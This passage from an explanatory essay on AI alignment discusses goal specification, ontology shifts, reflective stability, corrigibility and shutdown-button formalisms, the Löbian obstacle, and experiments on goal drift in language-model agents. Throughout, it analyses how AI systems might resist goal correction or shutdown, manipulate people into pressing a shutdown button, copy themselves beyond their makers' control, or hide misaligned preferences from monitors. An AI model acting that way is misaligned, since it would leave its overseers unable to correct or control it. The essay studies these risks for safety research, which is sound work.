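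The result still holds approximately when the two conditions have small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 more. The second batch usually shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The coin's bias explains everything the two batches have in common, and the theorem implies that knowing it would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

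This helps with an example from de Blanc, where an agent trained in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. If its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, the goal becomes unclear when the agent adopts quantum physics, because atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. But if they define the goal by whatever quantity all parts of the gas in the region share, the new theory must also contain that quantity, provided the theory makes the same predictions about the gas and explains what its parts have in common.

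Scientists usually adopt a new theory for the predictions on which it differs from the old one, but the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old theory already predicted correctly. Natural latents don't always exist, and many things people care about may not be natural latents. A private grief, for instance, may leave no trace that an observer could recover from two separate places. Even when a natural latent exists, somebody still has to find it in the new model.

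At the end of 2025, John Wentworth assessed natural latents as a starting point, not yet a theory of abstraction. They show which information matters at a distance, but are much less informative about how a mind will represent it. One commenter on that assessment objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and so may be natural for people but not for an AI. The theorem doesn't settle the chimpanzee question either. "Feels empathy" and "has recursive language" could both carry over to a new theory intact, and people would still have to decide how much each one matters.

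### Trusting the system to work it out

People have kept caring about their children through several revolutions in physics, so perhaps a capable system would also keep its goal when its picture of the world changes. Alex Turner makes a similar argument in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which describes how simple training might produce an AI that makes many diamonds, though not as many as possible. In his account, the AI's decisions come to depend on an ordinary concept of diamond, like a person's. Training strengthens that concept's role each time it leads to a reward, so stranger concepts that the system learns later don't displace it. Once the system can think about its own future, it also has a reason to protect the concept, because losing it would mean fewer diamonds.

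Turner doesn't think the system needs an exact definition. He argues that it will steer towards typical diamonds, and that it can make plenty of those without deciding whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count. That seems right for a system that only has to make many diamonds. It is less reassuring for one that searches for whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still counts as a diamond, since that may well be an unusual case.

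The argument also assumes that the system tries to preserve its old concept, and intelligence alone wouldn't make it do so. A diamond maximiser that could consider universes in which atoms have nuclei could probably work out what its programmers had meant by "diamond", but its program wouldn't use that knowledge to choose actions.

Turner lists a catastrophic ontology shift as an open question. For example, a system that thinks it is a robot, and values being near diamonds, might discover that it is really a program running on a distant server farm. It isn't clear what "near" would then mean to it. With complete interpretability, engineers could first put a copy of the system through that discovery and see what its values refer to afterwards, but they could do this only for discoveries they had anticipated.

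## Would a system keep the goal it was given once it can reflect on itself?

An edit determines what a network pursues now, but a capable system could later examine its own goal, retrain itself or build a replacement, and the goal might not survive. The system may change its goal on purpose, unlike an ontology shift, which can change the goal's meaning by accident. A goal is reflectively stable if the system still endorses and keeps it after examining and changing itself.

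A system can shape what will pursue the goal in the future without modifying its own weights, for example by writing the training data for its next version or handing part of its job to a program it has written.

### A goal that defends itself

Stephen Omohundro makes the standard argument that a goal will last in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals from modification unless their designers counteract the tendency. They will do this because a system judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Suppose a system's goal is to make vaccine, and someone proposes changing it to making perfume. The system expects to make a million doses if it refuses, and excellent perfume but no vaccine if it accepts. Judged by its current goal, making no vaccine is about the worst possible result.

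This is good news if the engineer wrote in the right goal. But suppose the engineer meant the goal to be keeping a hospital's patients healthy, but chose a neighbouring concept, patients who *report* feeling healthy. The system expects 95% of patients to report feeling well if its goal stays the same and 80% if the engineers correct it, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that a system would by default resist correction even if it knew that its programmers had meant something else. It might act as they intended until it was powerful enough to stop them from correcting it.

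With complete interpretability, engineers could read such a plan before the system carried it out. They would still have to look in time and recognise that the goal was wrong.

The argument applies to systems that foresee the results of changing their goals and choose accordingly. A network that runs mostly on habit might not resist anyone changing its goals. Omohundro also allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

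### Drives that the edit leaves in place

A network can hold several goals at once, as the cheese-seeking mouse did. If an edit changes only one of them, the others will still influence how the system chooses to change itself.

Suppose the new target has 60% of the weight in a system's choices, and a leftover drive to get high ratings from users has 40%. The system considers retraining itself in a way that would set the target back by 1 unit and advance the leftover drive by 2. The total is

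0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

so it goes ahead, although the target is the stronger of the two. If the retraining also gives the leftover drive more weight, the next such trade will be easier.

Language models show something similar when their instructions conflict with values from their training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In some runs they also added code comments that argued against the instruction. One instruction told the agent to save time by skipping a security check. In the runs with opposing comments, GPT-5 mini obeyed this instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it every time. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it mostly followed the instruction.

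The other two models rarely broke either instruction in that test, and one of them, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting privacy in another test. An instruction is also much weaker than an edited goal. The experiment still shows that a model's earlier tendencies can gradually return after an initial check has found nothing wrong.

In the thought experiment, an engineer could find and remove the leftover drives. Deciding which ones to remove would be harder, because a habit such as adding unrequested security checks is useful in most jobs even if it is a fault in one.

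In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky cites human history as a warning about reflection. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time human drives served that end fairly well. Late in the development of human intelligence, people began to reflect on themselves much more, culture shaped them more, and they invented contraception. Many things that had kept their behaviour in line with reproduction stopped working at about the same time. The comparison is weaker for an edited network, because natural selection never put a goal of leaving descendants into anyone's brain, but it still applies to whatever the edit leaves in place.

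### Nothing pulls the goal back

Even if the edit leaves no rival drives, the goal could still change through mistakes, and Yudkowsky argues that such mistakes don't correct themselves. Failed predictions expose a false belief, but not a wrong goal. He writes that there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning many goals that a system could examine and approve of. The hospital system whose goal is healthy patients and the one whose goal is good reports would each examine its own goal and find nothing to change.

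Omohundro's argument implies that nearly every goal is such a fixpoint, which makes the problem worse. A system that has shifted from the intended goal to a similar one will then protect the new goal.

A simple calculation shows how small slips could add up. Suppose that a system revises itself 10,000 times, and each revision moves some quantity by about 0.1% in a random direction. If the quantity is a belief, and evidence removes half of the accumulated error between revisions, the error stays at around 0.12%. If it is part of the goal and nothing corrects it, the errors build up with the square root of the number of revisions, and the typical error at the end is

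0.1% × √10,000 = 10%

If the slips tend to go in the same direction, the total is far larger. A monitor that compared each version only with the one before would measure only 0.1% changes. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for keeping models aligned as they repeatedly improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the original model.

A system that cares about its goal and knows that copying can introduce errors will also check each new version against the original. So the calculation is mainly a reason to worry about systems that change before they are competent enough to check, or that have no interest in checking.

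### What a system can prove about its successor

To preserve its goal, a system that plans to build a successor has to judge whether the successor will pursue that goal. It has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes decisions, because a system that could predict everything its successor will do would hardly need one.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this for systems that act only on proof, which became known as the Löbian obstacle. It comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". The theorem is:

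If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

In other words, T can confirm that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove the statement.

Now take an agent that performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, so it needs a general assurance that, for any action b,

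if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular b only if it can already prove that b is safe. To get the assurance for every b, the agent would have to prove in advance that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones. It can't, so it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if it has read every line of its own code and the successor's.

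An agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms. Given some system T₀, T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust one that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the agent uses T₀ and has no weaker system in the sequence to approve. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, although the purpose of building successors was presumably to prove more.

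Stuart Armstrong noticed, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. An agent that reasons this way only has to expect its successor to do at least as well as the alternatives, rather than prove that it will be right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to get some first positive results. In that paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of this research programme, the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification is whether an agent can trust itself.

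The agents in these results follow updateless decision theory, which means that they do what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face. In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its whole policy, a complete list of what to do in every situation, in a single decision. The proof goes like this:

1. Take any policy in which the agent modifies itself. For example, a robot rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron and acts differently afterwards.
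2. There is another policy with the same outward behaviour and no modification. The robot only pretends to use the soldering iron, then acts as if it had.
3. Assume that the world rewards agents only for outward behaviour. The two policies are then equally good.
4. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions at once has no later self to trust. They prove a more realistic version in which the agent decides one situation at a time without knowing what it will do in the others. This version relies on the strong assumptions that each self-modification can change only one other decision and that the agent knows how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare the second assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.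 Neither theorem rules out that an agent might change itself when it is indifferent about doing so.

Abram Demski is currently modelling human progress and AI progress as two reasoners with limited computing power and asking when one should trust the other, according to his research mentor page on the MATS website. Today's networks don't demand proofs before they act, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't show that they will lose their goals. It is better evidence that the theory is incomplete. Nobody can yet describe a realistic agent that improves itself and show that it will keep its goal.

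### The shutdown button

If nobody can be sure that the goal is right and will last, the makers have a reason to aim for corrigibility, so that they can still correct the system later. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he considers how to make it indifferent to the explosion instead.

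Soares and colleagues studied a small formal version of the problem. An agent takes an action a₁. Its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, the agent observes which, and it takes a second action a₂. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may be flawed, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function U that gives the agent a reason to:

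- shut down if someone presses the button;
- not prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not press it or cause anyone to press it;
- build only subsystems and successors that also obey the button;
- otherwise pursue U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. But if continuing to work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains by disabling the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutting down to 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both values to 10 works only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, continuing to work becomes worth more than shutting down, and it again gains by disabling the button.

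Utility indifference replaces the fixed value with a correction that adjusts itself. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N as before. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

E is the average the agent expects after taking a₁. The correction adds exactly the utility the agent would lose by being shut down, so after any first action the agent expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to change the chance that someone presses the button. Since f depends only on the first action, it doesn't affect the agent's choice of the second, and an agent that sees the button pressed does shut down.

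This looks like a solution, but it fails the fourth requirement. Suppose that the agent is about to write software for heavy construction machinery. It can make the machines obey the shutdown button, at a cost of 1 unit of extra work, or it can save itself the trouble. With illustrative numbers:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses it | 99 | 100 |
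| U_S if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 99 | 100 |

The correction compensates the agent for the disaster as well as for the lost work. The agent therefore prefers the machines that ignore the button, and would still do so if the −1,000 were −1,000,000. For the same reason, it wouldn't accept the slightest inconvenience to preserve its own shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code. Yet Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as a basic requirement that the AI should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself.

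Soares and colleagues call the other failure managing the news. Suppose that the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10, so the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. The agent now expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would shut it down.

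Another version by Armstrong avoids the problem with the machines, but it makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. Soares and colleagues also object to adding penalties for deception and manipulation, because the agent would still search for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It is also unclear what U_S should reward, since stopping every crane at once could kill someone if the agent is halfway through putting up a building.

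None of these failures comes from opacity, because the agent's full description fits on a page and anyone who follows the algebra can see what it will do.

### Later proposals

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving the system the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone, which would also warn its makers that it had become capable of escaping. Presumably they would have to keep the shutdown button out of its reach until it had done some useful work. The main objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that the system would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this isn't so serious. That is plausible for a system that people can talk to and watch, but a capable system could also make very effective threats to get people to press the button.

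Another idea is to have the system value satisfying goals it may be given later as well as its present one. An edit to its goal is then no longer a pure loss. But the system gains a reason to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy, so the idea needs a further penalty to prevent that.

Demski and colleagues see corrigibility as a question of whether a system trusts people. Their theorems concern an agent that trusts its later self enough not to interfere with it. A corrigible system would similarly be willing not to interfere while people decide whether to change it. Demski and colleagues hope the same mathematics might eventually cover both cases, but so far it doesn't.

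### Goal drift in language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have measured how well AI agents keep to an assigned goal over long tasks. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received emails and news articles that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch.

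The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though every model drifted to some degree.

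Newer models did much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test and found practically no drift over 30 rounds of trading in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and could see its record of drifting, several continued to drift. Some could state the correct goal but still failed to sell the stocks that conflicted with it. Across all the trading tests, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

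Another of their experiments resembles editing a system's goal. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without telling it that anything had changed. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that failed to switch overlooked the new instructions or gave more weight to what they had been doing. Either way, someone who edits a system's goal may also have to deal with its notes, half-finished plans and record of past decisions, which all reflect the old goal.

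Menon and colleagues also say that an agent that resists drift may be harder to correct. A low drift score is therefore reassuring only if the agent's goal is right.

All of this concerns distraction and imitation. Arike and colleagues say they studied unintentional drift, and none of the agents was deciding what its successor should want. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closer to deliberate change. Stroganov gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own standing instructions, starting from a blank page, and let them decide when to stop. Over 54 runs, the two Claude models always said they were finished. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs, and one that Stroganov extended reached its 101st version. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the instructions written by all six models.

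The model's weights never changed during those hundred rounds, so the result doesn't show that a goal would survive self-modification. The same trained model wrote every version of the instructions, and it isn't surprising that it kept writing down the same values. Stroganov also measured only the content of the instructions, not how the models behaved under them. An experiment on reflective stability would have to let a system change whatever made it prefer those values, and then see what it preferred.

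### Editing again

With complete interpretability, engineers could also repeat the edit whenever the system changes its goal, as they might after an ontology shift. They could pause the system first so that it couldn't resist the edit.

The system could still resist before the pause, for example by copying itself to a computer that its makers don't control. They would see this intention if they read its plans before it acted, but that may be hard if it makes thousands of decisions in the time they take to read one. The hospital system could also resist openly, by making itself so useful that patients would die during a pause. Its makers may then understand its motive completely and still hesitate to stop it.

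Repeated editing also requires the system to stay readable. The thought experiment assumes that people can read the current network, but a system that redesigns itself may produce one that works differently. Unless its goal includes being readable, it will have no reason to reject a faster design that nobody understands. Developers can also accidentally make a system harder to read. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

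Even if we assume that everything the system will ever build is also interpretable, people would still have to do the interpreting. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that when a system revises its process for improving itself, any guarantees about the old process have to be checked again. These checks have to be very reliable. If each revision independently has a 99.9% chance of leaving the system both readable and willing to accept correction, the chance that a thousand revisions all do so is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Developers could forbid any change they haven't approved, but they would then fall behind a competitor who allows unapproved changes.

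Yudkowsky and Nate Soares began working on alignment before neural networks dominated AI, when they thought people would probably have to understand intelligence to build it. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that even then they expected alignment to be difficult, partly because an AI would change itself over time.

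An engineer might try to get round this by making the goal require every successor to be as readable and as easy to correct as the original. This requirement is a slightly broader version of the fourth requirement for the shutdown button, and an agent built on utility indifference wouldn't give up any progress on its normal goal to meet it.

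## Is the remaining difficulty about intelligence or about neural networks?

The agent with the shutdown button and the program that paused Tetris both go wrong even though anyone can read their full descriptions. These failures suggest that some of the difficulty of goal specification would arise in any capable system, however people build it. Many people who work on AI still expect readable networks to remove most of the difficulty, and Cammarata's October 2026 essay encouraged that expectation.

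### The case that opacity is most of it

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that "solving" interpretability would solve many of the hardest problems in AI safety, or at least bring them much closer to being solved. Developers could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, turn up the good parts, and find out exactly why a model did something strange. They could also watch it at work with something like a near-perfect brain scan, and catch it lying or obeying a user who had bypassed its safeguards.

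He compares neural networks with steam engines, which people ran for a long time knowing only that they worked, until scientific study of them produced thermodynamics. Networks have an advantage over most of nature as a subject of study, because researchers already have perfect information about what happens inside them and lack only understanding. Ball cautions that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows.

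Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* was less cautious and took the essay to mean that alignment is probably solvable. It quotes Cammarata's remark that he doesn't think we can solve alignment if we don't know what we're building. That remark implies that understanding the network is necessary for alignment, but the newsletter treats understanding as nearly sufficient. We can't check a network's goals without understanding it, but understanding it won't tell us which goals to specify.

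Specialists were less enthusiastic about the essay. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were hailing it as a historic event while interpretability researchers called it fine. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate concerns current progress, so it doesn't apply to the thought experiment, which assumes complete interpretability.

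In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a case for optimism about AI that doesn't depend on interpretability. Developers can already see every weight, and the training algorithm computes which way to adjust each one to get more of the behaviour they reward. Nobody can do that to a human brain. Parents and teachers have only words, rewards and punishments, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. Belrose and Pope argue that if such weak tools work on people, much stronger ones should work on AI. They also argue that a secret plot would take up circuitry, which training would tend to dismantle and reuse for something that improves the score.

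Developers do have an unusual amount of control, but only over behaviour that somebody scores. The same kind of training produced the mouse that went to the corner, and it didn't remove the habit because the habit barely lowered the mouse's score in the training mazes. A plot that didn't lower the score could survive in the same way, especially if its circuitry was also useful for something else. Children also start out with much in common with the people who raise them, which a network may not. Complete interpretability would make this case for optimism much stronger, since developers could correct a motive before it had affected any behaviour.

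### "Only one step"

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with all of this. On If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, they write that reading an AI's thoughts would be a step towards the easier problem of aligning a mind that people understand, "but only one step". They add that reading a mind is a long way from understanding it in detail or knowing how to change it.

The thought experiment assumes we can read a network, understand it in detail, and edit it predictably, so it completes several of their steps at once. Their claim that the easier problem was also hard still applies, since it predates the dominance of neural networks.

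An OpenAI employee predicted that Cammarata's news would make even Yudkowsky lower his estimate of the chance of disaster. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, interprets Yudkowsky as having lowered it slightly, which would fit Yudkowsky's view. Suppose a good outcome requires that developers can read their networks and that they can solve everything else, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that two people agree that a discovery raises the chance of the first from 5% to 50%. If one person gives the second a 90% chance, their estimate of the chance of a good outcome rises from 4.5% to 45%. If the other gives it 10%, their estimate rises from 0.5% to 5%, and they still consider disaster very likely.

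Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He says the essay doesn't show that alignment will soon be handled, but in *AI #191* he calls it excellent news that substantially lowers the estimated difficulty.

One reason for the gloomier view is that being able to see a bad goal doesn't mean knowing how to create a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alarm that goes off whenever an AI notices that its preferences differ from its operators'. The operators could stop using the AI, or they could retrain it until the alarm stopped, which might only teach it to hide the difference. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* similarly argues that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us doesn't let us build a stronger one that isn't.

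Engineers in the thought experiment would have a better option, because they could remove the motive that set off the alarm. That would be a large improvement, but a system in which nobody can find anything bad isn't necessarily good. A medical assistant that flatters patients and hides its mistakes would become honest if engineers removed those tendencies, but they would still have to give it some way to weigh a longer life against a less painful one.

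Removing the bad parts may also be harder than Ball's description suggests, because they may not be separate parts. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could remove just the machinery that makes a language model invent answers. Deception could be similarly hard to isolate, because it requires modeling what people believe and predicting what would change their minds, which a good teacher also does. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata calls "deception" a useful first label for something whose building blocks probably have a finer structure that matters for alignment. With complete interpretability, engineers could see that structure, and might be able to remove the decision to deceive while keeping the skills that deception shares with teaching.

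Elon Musk's plan to build a "truth-seeking" AI has both kinds of problem. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* recounts how Musk's company xAI instructed its model Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tinkered with the instructions and complained that the trouble lay deeper in the model. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to nobody knowing how to give an AI exact desires. Complete interpretability would largely fix that. It would not fix the other problem they raise, which is that a superintelligence that did care about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people healthy, happy and free isn't an efficient way to produce truths.

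Ball and his opponents are partly talking about different problems. He mentions cheating, deception and users who get around safeguards, where nearly everyone agrees what the system should have done. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking mainly about what a system far more capable than people should want. Ball is probably right that readable networks would remove many of the problems developers struggle with now, but Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about those more capable systems.

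### Why the world corrects beliefs and not goals

Yudkowsky's point that failed predictions expose a false belief but not a wrong goal also suggests that a capable system's goal will be harder to get right than its beliefs about the world. Suppose a system plans a city's bus routes. If it wrongly believes that a bridge is open, its buses arrive late and it learns that the bridge is closed. But suppose its makers wanted it to shorten everyone's journeys, and it learned to shorten only those of passengers who pay by card, because the training data recorded only those journeys. It then cuts the routes used mostly by people who pay cash. All its predictions come true, and nothing has gone wrong by its own standard.

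In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why minds that evolved for life on the ground could get people to the Moon. He sees no equally simple core to wanting the right things, so he expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

The remaining difficulty has little to do with neural networks. A hand-written program that learned about bridges, but whose goal counted only passengers who pay by card, would cut the same routes. People could still correct the goal, because passengers who pay cash would complain and the makers could change it. With complete interpretability, the makers could change it before the system cut any routes, because they could read "passengers who pay by card" in the system.

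So people can partly correct a system's goals, as the world corrects its beliefs, provided that they can tell a right goal from a wrong one. They could easily do so in the bus example. It would be much harder if the system had to decide how many minutes of everyone else's time a detour to one remote village is worth, since no failed prediction or obvious mistake would reveal the answer.

### What an ideal agent can prove about a real one

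The gloomier view also relies on agents that nobody could build. The diamond maximiser has unlimited computing power and code written entirely by people, yet it still fails. The view is right that opacity doesn't cause such agents' problems, because nothing about them is opaque.

A readable network would have the same problem only if it shared whatever caused the problem in the ideal agent, and this varies from case to case. The Löbian obstacle has little bearing on networks, because they don't act only on proof. The diamond maximiser's trouble is more relevant, because an engineer who ties a network's goal to one internal quantity could recreate the problem. The program that paused Tetris was an ordinary computer program rather than an ideal agent, and its goal was wrong.

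Unlimited computing power can create a difficulty, because an agent that considers every possible plan will find every loophole in its goal, including many that a system with less time would never find. Critics can therefore reasonably argue that some of the famous failures depend on perfect maximisation, and that real systems will maximise less thoroughly.

A simple model shows how much the sloppiness helps. Suppose a system chooses among the plans it has thought of, and the chance that it picks a given plan is proportional to

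e^(score ÷ T)

Here T measures how willing the system is to accept a lower score. As T approaches zero, the system becomes a perfect maximiser.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 and there is a 0.1% chance that somebody switches the system off first. An ordinary plan then scores 0.999. One plan in 10,000 also disables the off switch, without any penalty, and scores 1. If T is 0.01, the system picks the plan that disables the switch about once in 9,000 tasks, hardly more often than if it chose at random. If T is 0.0001, it picks that plan 69% of the time.

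A sloppy system seems much safer only when it gains little, compared with T, from disabling the switch. If the chance that somebody switches it off is 10%, an ordinary plan scores only 0.9, and the sloppy system, with T still at 0.01, also disables the switch 69% of the time. On this model, arguments about ideal agents predict a sloppy system's behaviour badly when little is at stake and much better when a lot is, as when someone wants to replace its goal or shut it down for good.

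### Systems with no single score

In the model, everything the system cares about adds up to one score, but real systems may not work that way. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory describes a trained system as a collection of learned influences on its decisions, each strongest in situations like those that formed it. The mouse drawn to both the cheese and the corner fits this description fairly well. In such a system, a habit of following instructions could outweigh even a large advantage from disabling a switch.

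According to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, but he still puts the probability of doom at 25%.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply on If Anyone Builds It with an argument that doesn't require a perfect maximiser. They say that the machinery that lets an AI notice and exploit real advantages in many different fields will also lead it to notice the advantage of getting round its operators, because that advantage is real. This is a convincing reason to think an AI would notice the advantage. But people notice chances to cheat their employers all the time, and many don't take them, so the argument also needs a reason to think that an AI wouldn't restrain itself. One possible reason is that developers reward results, and restraint often gets in the way.

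Complete interpretability would help settle this dispute more than it would any of the others. Engineers could see whether a particular system chooses between plans using one quantity or many competing influences, and what would happen to its restraint as the stakes rose. They would have to check again after the system learned more or changed itself.

### Would a modest goal be enough?

An engineer who can't specify human values might settle for a smaller goal, such as running one laboratory for a year, asking when in doubt, and then stopping. Yudkowsky would accept a very imperfect goal, but he argues in *AGI Ruin* that a system weak enough to be safe wouldn't change the situation. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that somebody has to use AI for a task large enough to prevent that,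 and that no system capable of such a task is safe merely because it is weak.

This part of the difficulty comes from competition between developers, not from intelligence or neural networks. The argument would be much weaker if governments could make every developer stop at modest systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do want humanity to back off. Complete interpretability wouldn't make anyone sign an agreement to do so, but it might make one easier to enforce, because inspectors could check what a system was built to pursue.

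Giving a system a modest task doesn't guarantee that its abilities will be modest either. *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. A system that can run a laboratory can probably do many other things, some of them dangerous. Editing its goal would limit what it tries to do but leave those abilities in place, so safety would depend heavily on that one edit.

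Alignment research is the modest task that attracts the most interest. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Anthropic seems to treat getting AI to solve alignment as a central part of its strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people can't reliably tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. If developers reject the proposals they recognise as flawed and keep asking for more, they may eventually get one whose flaws they can't see.

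Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. The reviewers accept all 10 and catch the flaws in 90% of the other 990, so they accept 109 proposals, 99 of them flawed. If 100 of the 1,000 had been sound, the same reviewers would have accepted slightly fewer flawed proposals than sound ones. The share of accepted proposals that are flawed therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is right.

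With complete interpretability, the reviewers could also see whether the AI believed in its own proposal or was working out which parts they wouldn't understand. This would expose deliberate traps but not honest mistakes, though the reviewers could at least see how confident the AI was and which steps it hadn't checked. The approach therefore seems worth trying alongside other methods if the tools exist.

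### Second chances

How much the remaining difficulty matters depends on whether people can correct a system's errors after deploying it. If they can, a slightly wrong goal is an ordinary engineering problem. Engineers normally learn from their mistakes, and Yudkowsky thinks they could solve alignment the same way if they had unlimited tries. But he expects them to have only one try at the level of intelligence where a failure kills everyone, and in *AGI Ruin* he says most of the danger ultimately comes from this limit.

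Developers have had some practice with failures. *Media Monitor* mentions revelations in the summer of 2026 that swarms of AI agents from leading firms had broken containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the firms' knowledge. People survived this and can learn from it. Readable networks would reduce the problem of firms not noticing such failures.

Yudkowsky replies to the optimist that small failures may not resemble large ones. A system has no reason to consider replacing its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding, so tests on weaker systems may never involve that choice. Engineers with complete interpretability could work out what a system would choose without giving it the chance to act. But they would have to think of the situation first, and Yudkowsky expects many new problems to appear at about the same time if abilities grow quickly.

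He also doubts that people could check a very capable system's plans by reading them. People in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't have known why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they had never heard of. Similarly, people could see a much more capable system's entire plan and still be surprised by its result.

This argument is weaker in the thought experiment than today. The people of the thirteenth century had only the design, whereas the engineers could also read the system's predictions. They wouldn't need to understand refrigeration to find the prediction that the room will get colder, as long as they could translate it. They could then ask whether anybody wanted a colder room. They would still miss any side effect that the system hadn't predicted, perhaps because its goal didn't require it to.
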